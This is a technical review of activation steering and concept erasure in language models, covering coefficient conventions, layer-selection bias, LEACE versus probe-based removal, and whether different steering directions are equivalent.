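The comparison doesn't include a full sweep, so it can't show how close the rule comes to the best choice. It also favours the rule, because Dang and Ngo picked the rotation angle that worked best with their own layers and used it for all the others. Rotating every layer probably needs a smaller angle than rotating only some.

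### Tuning the layer for one method

The same bias affects comparisons between estimators. Suppose the mean difference scores 60, 70 and 60 percent at layers 12, 14 and 16, while a probe direction scores 70, 60 and 50 percent. Both reach 70 percent at their best layer, but if a researcher picks the best layer for the mean difference, layer 14, and uses it for both, the mean difference appears 10 points better.

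Im and Li compared all methods at one site to keep the comparison fair, but they chose that site by testing only the mean difference across layers and at four places within each layer. Using a fixed site isolates the effect of the estimator at that site, but it doesn't show which estimator works best when each has a suitable site. The AxBench results suggest that the gap between methods can change considerably from layer to layer.

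Chance adds to the advantage if the researcher tunes and tests on the same questions. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is about 7 points. If 22 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would get about 63 percent by chance. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors. Testing on new questions removes this inflation, but a method will still be underrated if the researcher never tried its best layer.

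## How strongly the direction is applied

Adding a steering vector moves an activation by the coefficient times the vector's length. A comparison of two directions is therefore also a comparison of two lengths, unless the researcher makes the lengths equal. For a small push, the change in a later score, such as the log-odds of a polite reply, is about

α‖v‖(g·v̂)

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. The factor g·v̂ depends only on the direction, and α‖v‖ is the distance moved. Suppose that one vector has g·v̂ = 0.9 and a length of 1, and another has g·v̂ = 0.45 and a length of 20. With a coefficient of 1, the first changes the score by 0.9 and the second by 9, so the worse direction appears ten times better. Im and Li's comparison had this weakness, because the mean difference kept its natural length while the PCA vectors had length one.

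### Five conventions for the coefficient

Researchers scale steering vectors in at least five ways. To compare them, suppose the activations at some layer have a length of 100, and the average activation for polite text is 20 units from the average for impolite text. Suppose also that, along the direction between these two averages, the activations have a standard deviation of 11 and a maximum value of 32.

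| Convention | What a coefficient of 1 stands for | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Unit length | One unit | 1 |
| Standard deviation | The spread of activations along the direction | 11 |
| Natural length | The distance between the class means | 20 |
| Largest activation | The highest score on a set of texts | 32 |
| Fraction of the norm | The length of the activation itself | 100 |

Li and colleagues scaled the direction by standard deviations in their truthfulness experiments, and AxBench scales it by the largest activation. If an activation has length 100, adding a unit-length direction with a coefficient of 1 moves it by 1 percent of its length, which would hardly affect the output. If the direction is first scaled to the activation's length, the same coefficient adds a vector as long as the activation.

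The natural length of a direction also varies between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. The mean-difference direction was 12 to 27 percent as long as the activations, depending on the model, so a coefficient of 1 changed the activations by a different proportion in each. Larger models seemed easier to steer when they used raw coefficients and a fixed layer. The trend was no longer significant when they set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length and chose the layer and strength for each model using a separate set of concepts.

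The units alone don't explain the apparent trend, though, because the relative length of the mean difference didn't rise steadily with model size. The trend also stopped being significant when Wu, Zhao and Chen kept the raw coefficients but measured the target word's advantage over a control word instead of the target word's probability.

Even within one model, a vector's natural length is greater when it is estimated from fewer texts, because it contains more sampling error. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and a true mean difference of length 10, an estimate from six texts per class has a length of about 38, and one from 500 per class has a length of about 11. Adding either vector moves activations about 10 units towards the concept, but the first also moves them about 37 units in unrelated directions.

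This may explain a result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. For a vegan persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from more examples kept improving at higher ones. The difference between the average activations shrank with more examples, as expected if part of it was noise. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of this difference was almost uncorrelated with steering success (−0.05). Braun and colleagues' d′ may predict success better because it divides the difference by the spread within the classes.

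### How the output changes with strength

Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. For most behaviours, the trait became more pronounced at low coefficients, peaked, and then faded. Coherence and relevance kept falling as the coefficient rose, almost to zero. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains part of this pattern with a simplified model in which only the output matrix comes after the intervention. For each token z, M(z) measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the token is after texts with the concept than after texts without it. Steering multiplies the token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

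For example, suppose that a vector for joy has an M of 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "pleasant" and 0 for every other word. The probabilities, rounded to whole percentages, are then:

| α | "ecstatic" | "pleasant" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 1 | 6 | 20 | 74 |
| 2 | 26 | 32 | 43 |
| 3 | 60 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 | 84 | 14 | 3 |

The total probability of the two joyful words rises from 10 to 97 percent along an S-shaped curve. But "pleasant" peaks at a strength of about 2 and then declines, because a token gains probability only while its M is above the current average. At high strength, the model would write little except "ecstatic". A count of joyful words would keep rising, but a grader probably wouldn't call such a text joyful, which may be why Bas and Novak saw traits fade.

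Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for small steering strengths α, the prediction error in their model grows in proportion to α². The concept's probability initially grows in proportion to α, so each further small increase in α adds more error for about the same gain in probability.

They tested these predictions on 11 language models. The concept's probability mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except where punctuation became the most likely next token. The prediction error rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at high strengths. It levels off because transformers normalise the length of activations before using them. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the activation turns the activation by 45°. A vector ten times as long turns it by 84°, and normalisation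 then leaves almost nothing of the prompt. As the strength increases without limit, the output comes to depend only on the steering vector.

One can also set the strength as an angle. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering Through Angle* describes spherical steering, which rotates the activation towards the concept vector without changing the activation's length. According to the paper, this method beats adding the vector on several benchmarks, but earlier work hadn't established that the constant length was the reason.

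### Comparing whole curves

Comparing two methods at a single coefficient can favour the worse one. Suppose that, at a coefficient of 1, 60 percent of answers express the concept with method A, with a fluency of 70 out of 100, and 40 percent do with method B, with a fluency of 90. If raising B's coefficient to 2 brings it to 65 percent with a fluency of 75, B does better on both measures than A did at a coefficient of 1.

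Plotting expression of the concept against fluency over a range of coefficients avoids this mistake. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) does so for seven styles of question. For five, the output matched the target style better as the coefficient rose, at first with little loss of fluency. The plots of style match against coefficient connect only the points graded above 4.0 for fluency and format, so readers can see which gains came with usable text.

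A simpler option is to set the same limit on quality loss for every method, so that their scores are comparable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing the strength that makes the model's output express the concept most while quality loss stays under a fixed limit.

Many papers don't measure how much steering harms the model's performance, or measure it in ways that underestimate the harm, according to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*. It suggests testing the steered model on small versions of standard benchmarks and on how well it predicts high-quality text. Without such measurements, steering can look better than it is. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering slightly beat prompting at expressing personality traits, by 90.8 points to 87.9. But across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 49 points for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones.

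### Extracted directions on 500 concepts

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić reported how steering strength affects results for three kinds of extracted direction. They steered Gemma-2-2B towards AxBench's 500 concepts and graded the outputs on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2. They tried scaling each direction to several fractions of the activation's length at each layer. The "in-context direction" is the change in the last token's activation when the prompt includes four examples of the concept.

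| Direction | Layers | Selected fraction | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | All | 0.04 | 0.207 |
| Mean difference | Layer 20 | 0.4 | 0.180 |
| In-context direction | All | 0.01 | 0.166 |
| Principal component | All | 0.005 | 0.160 |

Doubling the fraction for the mean difference at every layer from 0.04 to 0.08 lowered its score from 0.207 to 0.017, and the text degenerated. This direction scored highest when each direction was used at its own best strength, but it would have looked useless in a test at 0.08 alone.

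The selected fractions differ by a factor of 80, partly because the residual stream carries every addition forward. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. If the directions and activation lengths were the same at every layer, adding 0.04 of the activation's length at each would move the final activation by 1.04 times its length. So 0.04 at every layer isn't necessarily weaker than 0.4 at a single layer.

Steering with the principal component worked best at 0.005, the smallest fraction tested. The model's answers were fluent but rarely contained the concept, so this setting may have been close to no steering.

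Gröger and colleagues also trained one vector per layer on example answers. These vectors scored 0.867, higher than the extracted directions. A badly chosen coefficient can't explain the gap, because they tuned the strength of the extracted directions. But the extracted directions had to use the same fraction at every layer, while training could set a different length for each layer's vector. This difference may explain part of the gap.

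The trained vectors were also sensitive to their length. In tests of nine behaviours on 18 models, they kept at least 90 percent of their effect only between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained length. They kept as much when the researchers rotated them by up to 34°, which moves the tip of a vector by 0.58 of its length, farther than either change in length does. Changing a vector's direction therefore weakened its effect less than changing its length, for the same movement of the tip. For personality and format traits, the limit fell to 13° when the researchers rotated a vector towards the one for another trait.

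### Sharp directions

Vectors of the same length can have different side effects, because the output is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Azizi and colleagues measured this sensitivity in their October 2026 analysis of curvature. Doubling the coefficient doubles the gradient's contribution to the change in loss but quadruples the curvature's, so curvature matters more as steering gets stronger.

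They estimated the curvature for four behaviours on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest one they estimated, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. They then subtracted each mean difference's component along the 15 directions with the highest curvature from it.

This component made up only 1 to 5 percent of the vector's squared length. Removing it shortened the vector by less than 3 percent, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of more than 0.97 with the original. Yet on Llama, with a coefficient of 3, removing the component reduced the divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities by a factor of three to four. Two vectors with almost the same length and direction can therefore have very different side effects.

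The corrected vectors, which are shorter, also gave better results in all 25 tests on generated text. In one set of tests, the vectors were mean differences meant to make Qwen refuse harmful requests more often. The original vectors lowered refusal from 78 percent to between 36 and 44 percent, while the corrected ones raised it to between 88 and 98 percent. A lower coefficient would probably have brought refusal with the original vectors back only to about 78 percent, so strength alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

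The size of the benefit may depend on the quality of the original vector. Azizi and colleagues extracted each vector from only 20 pairs, so part of what they removed could be sampling error. They also estimated the curvature from the probability of a single first token, such as "I" for refusal, although a variant with several tokens gave similar results in one test.

### One vector for four tasks

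In these experiments, applying a direction more strongly produces more of the same concept until the text deteriorates. By contrast, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a vector that steers a language model for a different task at each of four lengths. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

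The first experiment contradicts the idea that a vector's length represents the intensity of a feature, and the second contradicts the idea that adding two vectors combines their features. If a direction's effect depends on its length, a label such as "negative sentiment" is incomplete unless it also gives the length. Two researchers could test the same direction at different lengths, give it different names, and both describe their results correctly.

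Hewitt attributes the results to highly non-linear processing in the model. However, simple addition can produce similar effects, at least for single words. Suppose that the vectors v₁ and v₂ change the scores of three words as follows:

| Vector | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 5 | −5 | 3 |
| v₂ | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The first vector favours A, the second favours B, and their sum favours C. Similarly, the vector for joy favoured "pleasant" at one strength and "ecstatic" at a higher one, although both words' scores rose linearly. Hewitt's vectors could therefore be mixtures of features that each behave linearly, so the steering effects alone don't establish Hewitt's explanation. This arithmetic doesn't rule it out, though, because whole answers are more complicated than single words.

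The evidence is also limited because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way. The experiments show that such vectors exist, but not that a mean difference for politeness would behave like one. Hewitt anticipates the objection that the trained vectors are unnatural, but sees no reason to consider mean differences or SAE vectors more natural. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define it formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but argues that safety researchers shouldn't rely on linearity.

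Some evidence suggests that extracted vectors keep the same meaning as steering strength changes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites work by Bigelow and colleagues in which a concept's log-probability rose linearly with steering strength when its representation was linear, but describes the effects as less clear in other cases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found mostly S-shaped curves for mean differences, which also suggests that these vectors keep promoting the same concept over a useful range of strengths. To check this for a particular vector, a researcher has to test it at several lengths and look for other behaviours as well as the intended one.

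## Removing a direction instead of adding it

Researchers remove a direction to stop a model from using a concept, or to find out whether the model needs that concept. Removal requires a much more accurate direction than addition does, so a direction that works well when added can be nearly useless when removed.

### Why addition is more forgiving

Let θ be the angle between a chosen direction and the mean difference δ. Adding a vector along the chosen direction moves activations cos θ times as far towards the other class as adding a vector of the same length along δ. Ablating the chosen direction shrinks the gap between the class means to sin θ times its original length. At an angle of 20°, addition keeps 94 percent of the movement, but ablation leaves 34 percent of the gap.

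EleutherAI's blog post *diff in means* proves a related result about addition. Suppose a later layer computes a score β·h, with unknown weights β, that is at least slightly useful for telling the classes apart. Then β·δ is positive, so adding the difference in means δ always raises the score. Any other direction would lower some useful score. But a model uses particular weights, and adding any direction within 90° of them raises the score.

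### The equal-means result

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that to keep any linear classifier from beating a constant guess, removal must, and need only, leave the classes with the same average activation. A constant guess gives every text the same prediction.

The theorem applies to convex losses, such as the one that logistic probes minimise. With such a loss, a classifier's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on the class's average activation. If the two classes have the same average activation, the classifier gives both averages the same score, so it can do no better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, some classifier does better than a constant guess. For two equally large classes, the first training step of a logistic probe with zero initial weights is along the mean difference, as Im and Li showed, and a small enough step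 lowers the loss.

Projecting out the difference between the mean activations with and without a concept makes the two means equal, so this single step prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept. Projecting out any other single direction leaves part of the difference in place.

The guarantee has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank texts better than chance when both classes have the same average. For example, if a score is 0 for every impolite text, 1 for 90 percent of polite texts and −9 for the other 10 percent, both averages are 0, yet a random polite text outscores a random impolite one 90 percent of the time. Classes with equal averages can also differ in spread, which a nonlinear classifier can detect.

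### Ablation in the two-dimensional example

In the politeness example, δ = (2, 0) and Σ = [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 4]]. After we ablate a direction w, the best remaining linear detector has

d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ − (wᵀΣ⁻¹δ)² / (wᵀΣ⁻¹w)

The first term is the original d′², and the second is the part that ablation removes. They are equal only if w is a multiple of δ.

| Direction removed | Angle | Gap left | Best remaining d′ | Texts classified correctly |
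|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 3.02 | 93% |
| Mean difference | 0° | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| PCA, sign-flipped differences, well-matched pairs | 5° | 9% | 0.09 | 52% |
| Linear discriminant | −21° | 35% | 0.33 | 56% |
| PCA, sign-flipped differences, unrelated pairs | 54° | 81% | 2.09 | 85% |
| PCA, both classes pooled | 62° | 88% | 2.72 | 91% |
| PCA, positive examples only | 67.5° | 92% | 3.00 | 93% |

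If a later layer measured politeness with the discriminant, adding the discriminant would change its score slightly more than adding the mean difference would. For removal, the mean difference works better. Ablating the discriminant sets that one score to zero for every text, but other linear scores can still distinguish the classes.

Ablating the discriminant works fairly well here because it is only 21° from the mean difference. In Haufe and colleagues' example, where the angle is 63°, ablating the discriminant only lowers the best d′ from about 4.6 to 2.6, so a new classifier would still get about 90 percent of cases right.

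### How LEACE changes activations least

Ablating the mean difference in the example deletes the x-coordinate entirely, including variation that has nothing to do with politeness. Equal averages don't require this. Belrose and colleagues derived the linear map, plus a constant, that equalises the averages while changing activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. They call it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. With two classes, it amounts to

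h ← h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where w is the discriminant Σ⁻¹δ and μ is the average of all activations. The discriminant determines how much to subtract, and the subtraction runs along the mean difference. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, LEACE measures with the filter and subtracts the pattern.

If we measure x and y from their overall averages, LEACE replaces x with 0.375y, the value one would predict from y, and leaves y unchanged. The mean squared change is 1.44, compared with 2.00 for setting x to its average.

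Using the average also matters, because ordinary directional ablation sets the component along a direction to zero instead of its average. If the average of x were 10, ordinary ablation would produce a mean squared change of 102. It would equalise the class averages just as well but move every activation far from its usual position. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that standard steering for erasure is a special case of LEACE.

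The size of the change can affect conclusions about a model. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA-7B, LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Orthogonal removal, which lacks LEACE's correction for correlations and its constant term, raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69. Both methods' results suggest that the model uses parts of speech, but someone who had tried only orthogonal removal would have overestimated how much the model relies on them.

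They also had to fit the erasers in layer order, applying each one before fitting the next, because erasing a concept at one layer changes the activations at later layers. Erasers fitted separately on the unmodified model may leave some of the concept behind.

### Repeated probe removal

Before LEACE, a common way to erase a concept was iterative nullspace projection, introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). The method trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out its weight vector, and repeats with a new classifier trained on what remains. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information.

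Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared the classifier method with projecting out a mean difference. The classifier method needed 10 to 15 rounds to hide gender in word vectors, while the mean difference needed one. Their classifiers were support vector machines, whose direction depends mostly on examples near the boundary between classes, whereas an average includes every example.

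Removing probe directions can fail to erase a representation even after many rounds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports attempts to erase the representation of correctness in five language models. The AUROC for classifying correctness was between 0.77 and 0.94 before removal and still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds of probe removal. An eraser trained specifically to defeat linear classifiers reduced it to about 0.5, which is chance level, in every model by removing a single direction.

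Removing many directions also damages other information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed information about words' grammatical roles from BERT, an older language model, and measured how well it could still predict words. Before the removal, its accuracy was 94.1 percent.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
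|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean differences | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Repeated probe removal left the model barely working, but removing random directions did even more damage, so the result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. With the other two methods, the damage was much larger than in the random control. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct roles as an extra input, accuracy rose to about 97 percent with either of these two methods, compared with 87 percent after repeated probe removal.

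### Ablating a probe direction as a test of use

Researchers often ablate a probe direction to test whether a model uses a concept, but the model can be using the concept even if performance hardly changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed this in small models trained on tasks such as parity, which requires tracking whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones.

After ablating each probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the modified activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. This can happen if a model stores the same value y in two coordinates, h = (y, y), and the original probe reads only the first. Ablating that probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate.

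On parity and a permutation task, ablating one direction reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. Repeated probe removal, which deleted up to 100 of 128 dimensions, reduced it by between 78 and 98 percent in nine of ten cases. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4 percent. The models' accuracy therefore depended on directions that the single ablation had left in place.

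A large drop in accuracy can also be misleading, because ablation can disrupt a model without removing the information it targets. On a task about nested brackets, ablating one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still decode the answer perfectly.

Jiang recommends retraining the probe after every ablation. The argument for doing so applies to probe directions but not to mean differences. Parity has only two classes, so by the equal-means result, removing the one difference between their means would prevent linear probes from detecting parity.

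### The utility-dataset comparison

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 blog post, was an early attempt to compare directions on classification, steering and removal together. The dataset contains pairs of sentences, one describing a more pleasant situation than the other. The post extracts directions from Llama-2-7B-chat by several methods, steers with equal strengths at each layer, and trains new classifiers after removing the directions.

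The logistic probe classified best, at about 83 percent, but steered worse than the other methods in later layers, and removing its direction had no visible effect on a new classifier. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" classified 78 percent of pairs correctly and steered well, but removing it also had no visible effect. Only removing the mean difference or the PCA direction of pair differences erased much of the information, and removing the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE.

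PCA probably worked because the two sentences in each of the dataset's pairs often differ by only a few words, and the more pleasant one can come first or second. The varying order has the same effect as the random signs in Beaglehole and colleagues' version of PCA, which comes close to the mean difference when pairs are well matched.

After removal with either LEACE or the mean difference, the new classifier's accuracy fell to 50 percent when it trained on the texts used to compute the eraser, but stayed above 50 percent when it trained on fresh texts. The eraser makes the class averages exactly equal only in the texts used to compute it, so they still differ in other texts.

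Sampling error is therefore a bigger problem for removal than for addition. In the earlier example, with 4,096 dimensions and a true mean difference of length 10, a direction estimated from 500 texts per class has a cosine of 0.93 with the true one, so adding it gives 93 percent of the intended movement. Ablating it leaves 37 percent of the gap between the class means, and a new classifier with enough data could still get 97 percent of texts right. If the direction is estimated from 5,000 texts per class, the classifier could still get 74 percent right.

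### Geometric Evolution Maps

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tested ablation on a much larger scale, with 17 concepts, such as sentiment and urgency, in 29 models. Each concept's direction was a mean difference computed from about 250 pairs. Henry measured how well the classes separated at the last layer, using a score similar to d′. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, ablating the concept's direction reduced separation by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for a random direction.

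The average leaves out 21 combinations in which ablation didn't reduce separation, most of them from two GPT-2 models. Including them would lower the average to at most 63.5 percent. Henry measured only activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether ablation changed the text the models generated.

The random control is weak because almost any direction related to the data would remove more than a random one. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/d of the total variance, and its expected squared cosine with any fixed direction is also 1/d. The models had between 512 and 5,120 dimensions, so a random direction should remove between 0.02 and 0.2 percent, and it did. Henry warns against treating the ratio between the two reductions as an effect size, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio.

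As a stronger control, Jiang ablated random directions along which the activations varied about as much as they did along the probe direction. The models lost at most 0.4 percent of their above-chance accuracy, so the amount of variance removed does not by itself explain the large drops from ablating some probe directions.

An ablation and its control also have to remove the direction at the same number of layers. In one test, ablation at the layers that Henry's method selects beat a control at similar depth in 361 of 382 cases, but the method ablated 2.6 layers on average and the control only one. When both ablated the same number, the method did better in 263 of 493 comparisons, about what is expected by chance, and Henry withdrew the claim that the layers it selects are special.

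Gemma-2-2B illustrates the effect of sampling error. Mean differences computed from two halves of its data had a cosine similarity of only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 for seven other models. By the split-half formula, the direction computed from all the data would have a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the true direction, so ablating it would leave more than a third of the gap. Henry reports that a probe's AUROC was still 0.95 after ablation on Gemma-2-2B, but fell from 0.995 to 0.64 on GPT-2. A researcher could mistake the Gemma result for evidence that the concept has no single direction.

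### Choosing directions and choosing how to remove them

Most comparisons change the direction and keep the removal method fixed. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) varies the two separately. Document embeddings are vectors that search engines use to find texts with similar meanings. They also encode a text's language, so a search may favour documents in the same language over those on the same subject.

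Kiepura and colleagues tried to remove information about language from embeddings of Swiss legal texts in German, French and Italian. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings and selected 32 of its decoder vectors without using the language labels. They then measured how well new classifiers could identify the language after removal. Before removal, classifiers could identify it almost perfectly.

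| Directions | Method of removal | AUROC of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 32 selected SAE directions | Orthogonal projection | 0.998 |
| The same 32 directions | LEACE | 0.616 |
| The same 32, multiplied by the covariance | Orthogonal projection | 0.616 |
| 32 random SAE directions | LEACE | 0.630 |
| Random directions from outside the SAE | LEACE | 0.819 |
| Random directions from outside the SAE, equal change to embeddings | LEACE | 0.781 |

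Choosing the SAE features carefully instead of randomly improved the result by 0.014, while changing the method of removal improved it by 0.382. Someone who had tried only orthogonal projection would have concluded that the SAE had found no features related to language.

Orthogonal projection worked less well than LEACE because it deletes only an embedding's score along each selected direction. Other parts of the embedding correlate with those scores and can still be used to identify the language. LEACE removes everything that correlates linearly with the scores. Once Kiepura and colleagues had multiplied the directions by the embeddings' covariance, which is how Haufe and colleagues convert a filter into a pattern, orthogonal projection worked as well as LEACE.

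The SAE directions were not clearly better than principal components, though. When the researchers removed enough principal components to change the embeddings as much as removing the SAE directions did, the AUROC was 0.600. Removing only the first component gave 0.906, so comparing the SAE with that alone would have made the SAE look much better.

Linear removal also left much of the information available to nonlinear classifiers. Using the true language labels, LEACE lowered the linear AUROC to 0.577, but a small neural network still reached 0.923. Search improved nonetheless, with the matching document in another language appearing among the top ten results 97 percent of the time, up from 49 percent before removal. Even orthogonal projection of the SAE directions, which had barely affected the classifiers, raised this figure to 89 percent. Removal can therefore reduce a concept's effect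 on a task even when classifiers can still detect the concept.

### One direction or several

The number of directions to remove depends on the extraction method. Hiding gender in word vectors took one direction when it was the difference between the class means, but 10 to 15 when the directions came from trained classifiers. The number of rounds of removal therefore doesn't measure how many directions a concept occupies. Success with one direction also doesn't show that the model uses only one, because removing the mean difference hides any two-class label from linear classifiers, regardless of how the model uses the concept.

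The same difficulty affects research on whether one direction or several mediate refusal. Arditi and colleagues argued for a single direction in 2024, and Wollschläger and colleagues argued for several in 2025. The answer depends partly on how researchers look for directions, because the mean difference between two sets of texts is always a single vector, while other methods can return several.

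## Whether different directions do the same work

Two extraction methods can give vectors that point in quite different directions but seem to steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this is expected because steering vectors are "non-identifiable", meaning that infinitely many vectors produce the same output and no test of a model's behaviour can pick out the right one. The argument holds under its assumptions, but their experiments don't show that the choice of extraction method is unimportant.

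### The null-space argument

To choose the next token, a model computes a list of scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. When the activation changes slightly, the logits change roughly in proportion. If we add αv to the activation,

change in logits ≈ αJv

where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the sensitivity of every logit to every entry of the activation. Now suppose that Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The vectors v₀ with this property make up the null space of J.

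For example, suppose activations have two entries, x and y, and the later layers don't use y. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 1), which is 45° away, or (1, 10), which is 84° away.

The argument covers adding a direction but not ablating one. Two vectors that have the same effect when added can have opposite effects when ablated. If the activation is (3, −4), ablating the direction of (1, 0) lowers x to 0, while ablating the direction of (1, 1) raises x to 3.5. If the activation is (3, 4), the first ablation still sets x to 0, but the second sets it to −0.5. The second result changes because ablation subtracts the activation's component along the direction, and for (1, 1) that component depends on y, even though the later layers ignore y.

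### Two readings of non-identifiability

The null space supports the argument if it means only that behaviour can't show which direction the model itself uses. It doesn't support reading the argument to mean that the extraction method doesn't matter for behaviour. Two vectors are equivalent only if their difference lies in the null space, and nothing guarantees this for vectors from different methods. In the example, one method might return (1, 0) and another (0, 1), and the second vector has no effect.

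In AxBench, ReFT-r1 steered far better than the probe. This doesn't contradict non-identifiability. Each vector has infinitely many equivalents, but these two methods' vectors aren't equivalents of each other.

The cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't determine whether they have the same steering effect. Let g be the direction that raises some score fastest, and suppose that two vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.5 with g. They raise the score equally, but their cosine with each other can be anything from −0.5 to 1. Now suppose instead that the two vectors have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and that the first has a cosine of 0.3 with g. The second could then have a cosine with g of anything from −0.15 to 0.69, so it might raise the score about twice as much as the first or slightly lower it.

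### Five traits in two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They scored the outputs with text classifiers and compared the scores using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Cohen's d has the same form as d′, but here it compares outputs rather than activations, and a low value means that two vectors steer alike. They treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

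In the first test, the researchers added a random vector perpendicular to the mean difference. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. With 100 prompts and independent scores, chance would give an average of about 0.11, so adding the random vectors had almost no detectable effect. However, the paper describes the random vectors as having length one and doesn't give the length of the mean difference. If the mean difference were 5 units long, adding a random vector would turn it by only 11°.

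Even a longer disturbance would probably have had little effect on the classifier scores, with or without a null space. A trait score is a single number, so to first order only a vector's component along g changes it. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with g. If the steering vector has a cosine of 0.3 with g, a random vector of the same length changes the score about 5 percent as much.

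Some other results fit the claim less well. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random directions one at a time, the average d was above 0.2 for sentiment on both models and for politeness on Llama. In a test of different kinds of prompt, the average reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these values to noisier classifier scores, but noisier scores should lower d, because the spread of the scores is its denominator.

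### The missing baseline

The second test compared the mean difference with a PCA vector from the same 50 pairs. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32 across the ten trait-model combinations, and d stayed below 0.27. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such low cosines, because in Braun's experiments, mean differences from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with a 500-pair reference for most datasets. Using 50 pairs would not usually be far worse.

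The comparison doesn't include unsteered outputs, so two vectors that both did nothing would have a d near zero and count as equivalent. The paper plots scores for the mean difference at strengths from 0 to 3 and reports that steering changes behaviour reliably, but those plots don't include the PCA vector.

The most surprising pair is for sentiment on Llama, with a cosine of −0.54 (an angle of 123°) and a d of 0.19. Both vectors could still raise sentiment, but only if neither had a cosine much above 0.5 with the direction that raises it most. It seems at least as likely that neither vector changed sentiment much at the strength tested. An unsteered baseline would have distinguished these explanations.

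### The logits moved almost as far

In a further test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared logits directly, without a classifier. They measured how far all the logits moved when they added the steering vector, when they then added a perpendicular vector of the same length, and when they replaced the steering vector with a random one.

| Model and trait | Unsteered to steered | Steered to steered plus perpendicular vector | Steered to random vector |
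|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 |

On Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved the logits 85 to 105 percent as far as steering did, depending on the trait. On Llama, it moved them 54 to 84 percent as far. If the perpendicular vectors lay mostly in the null space, the middle column would be close to zero.

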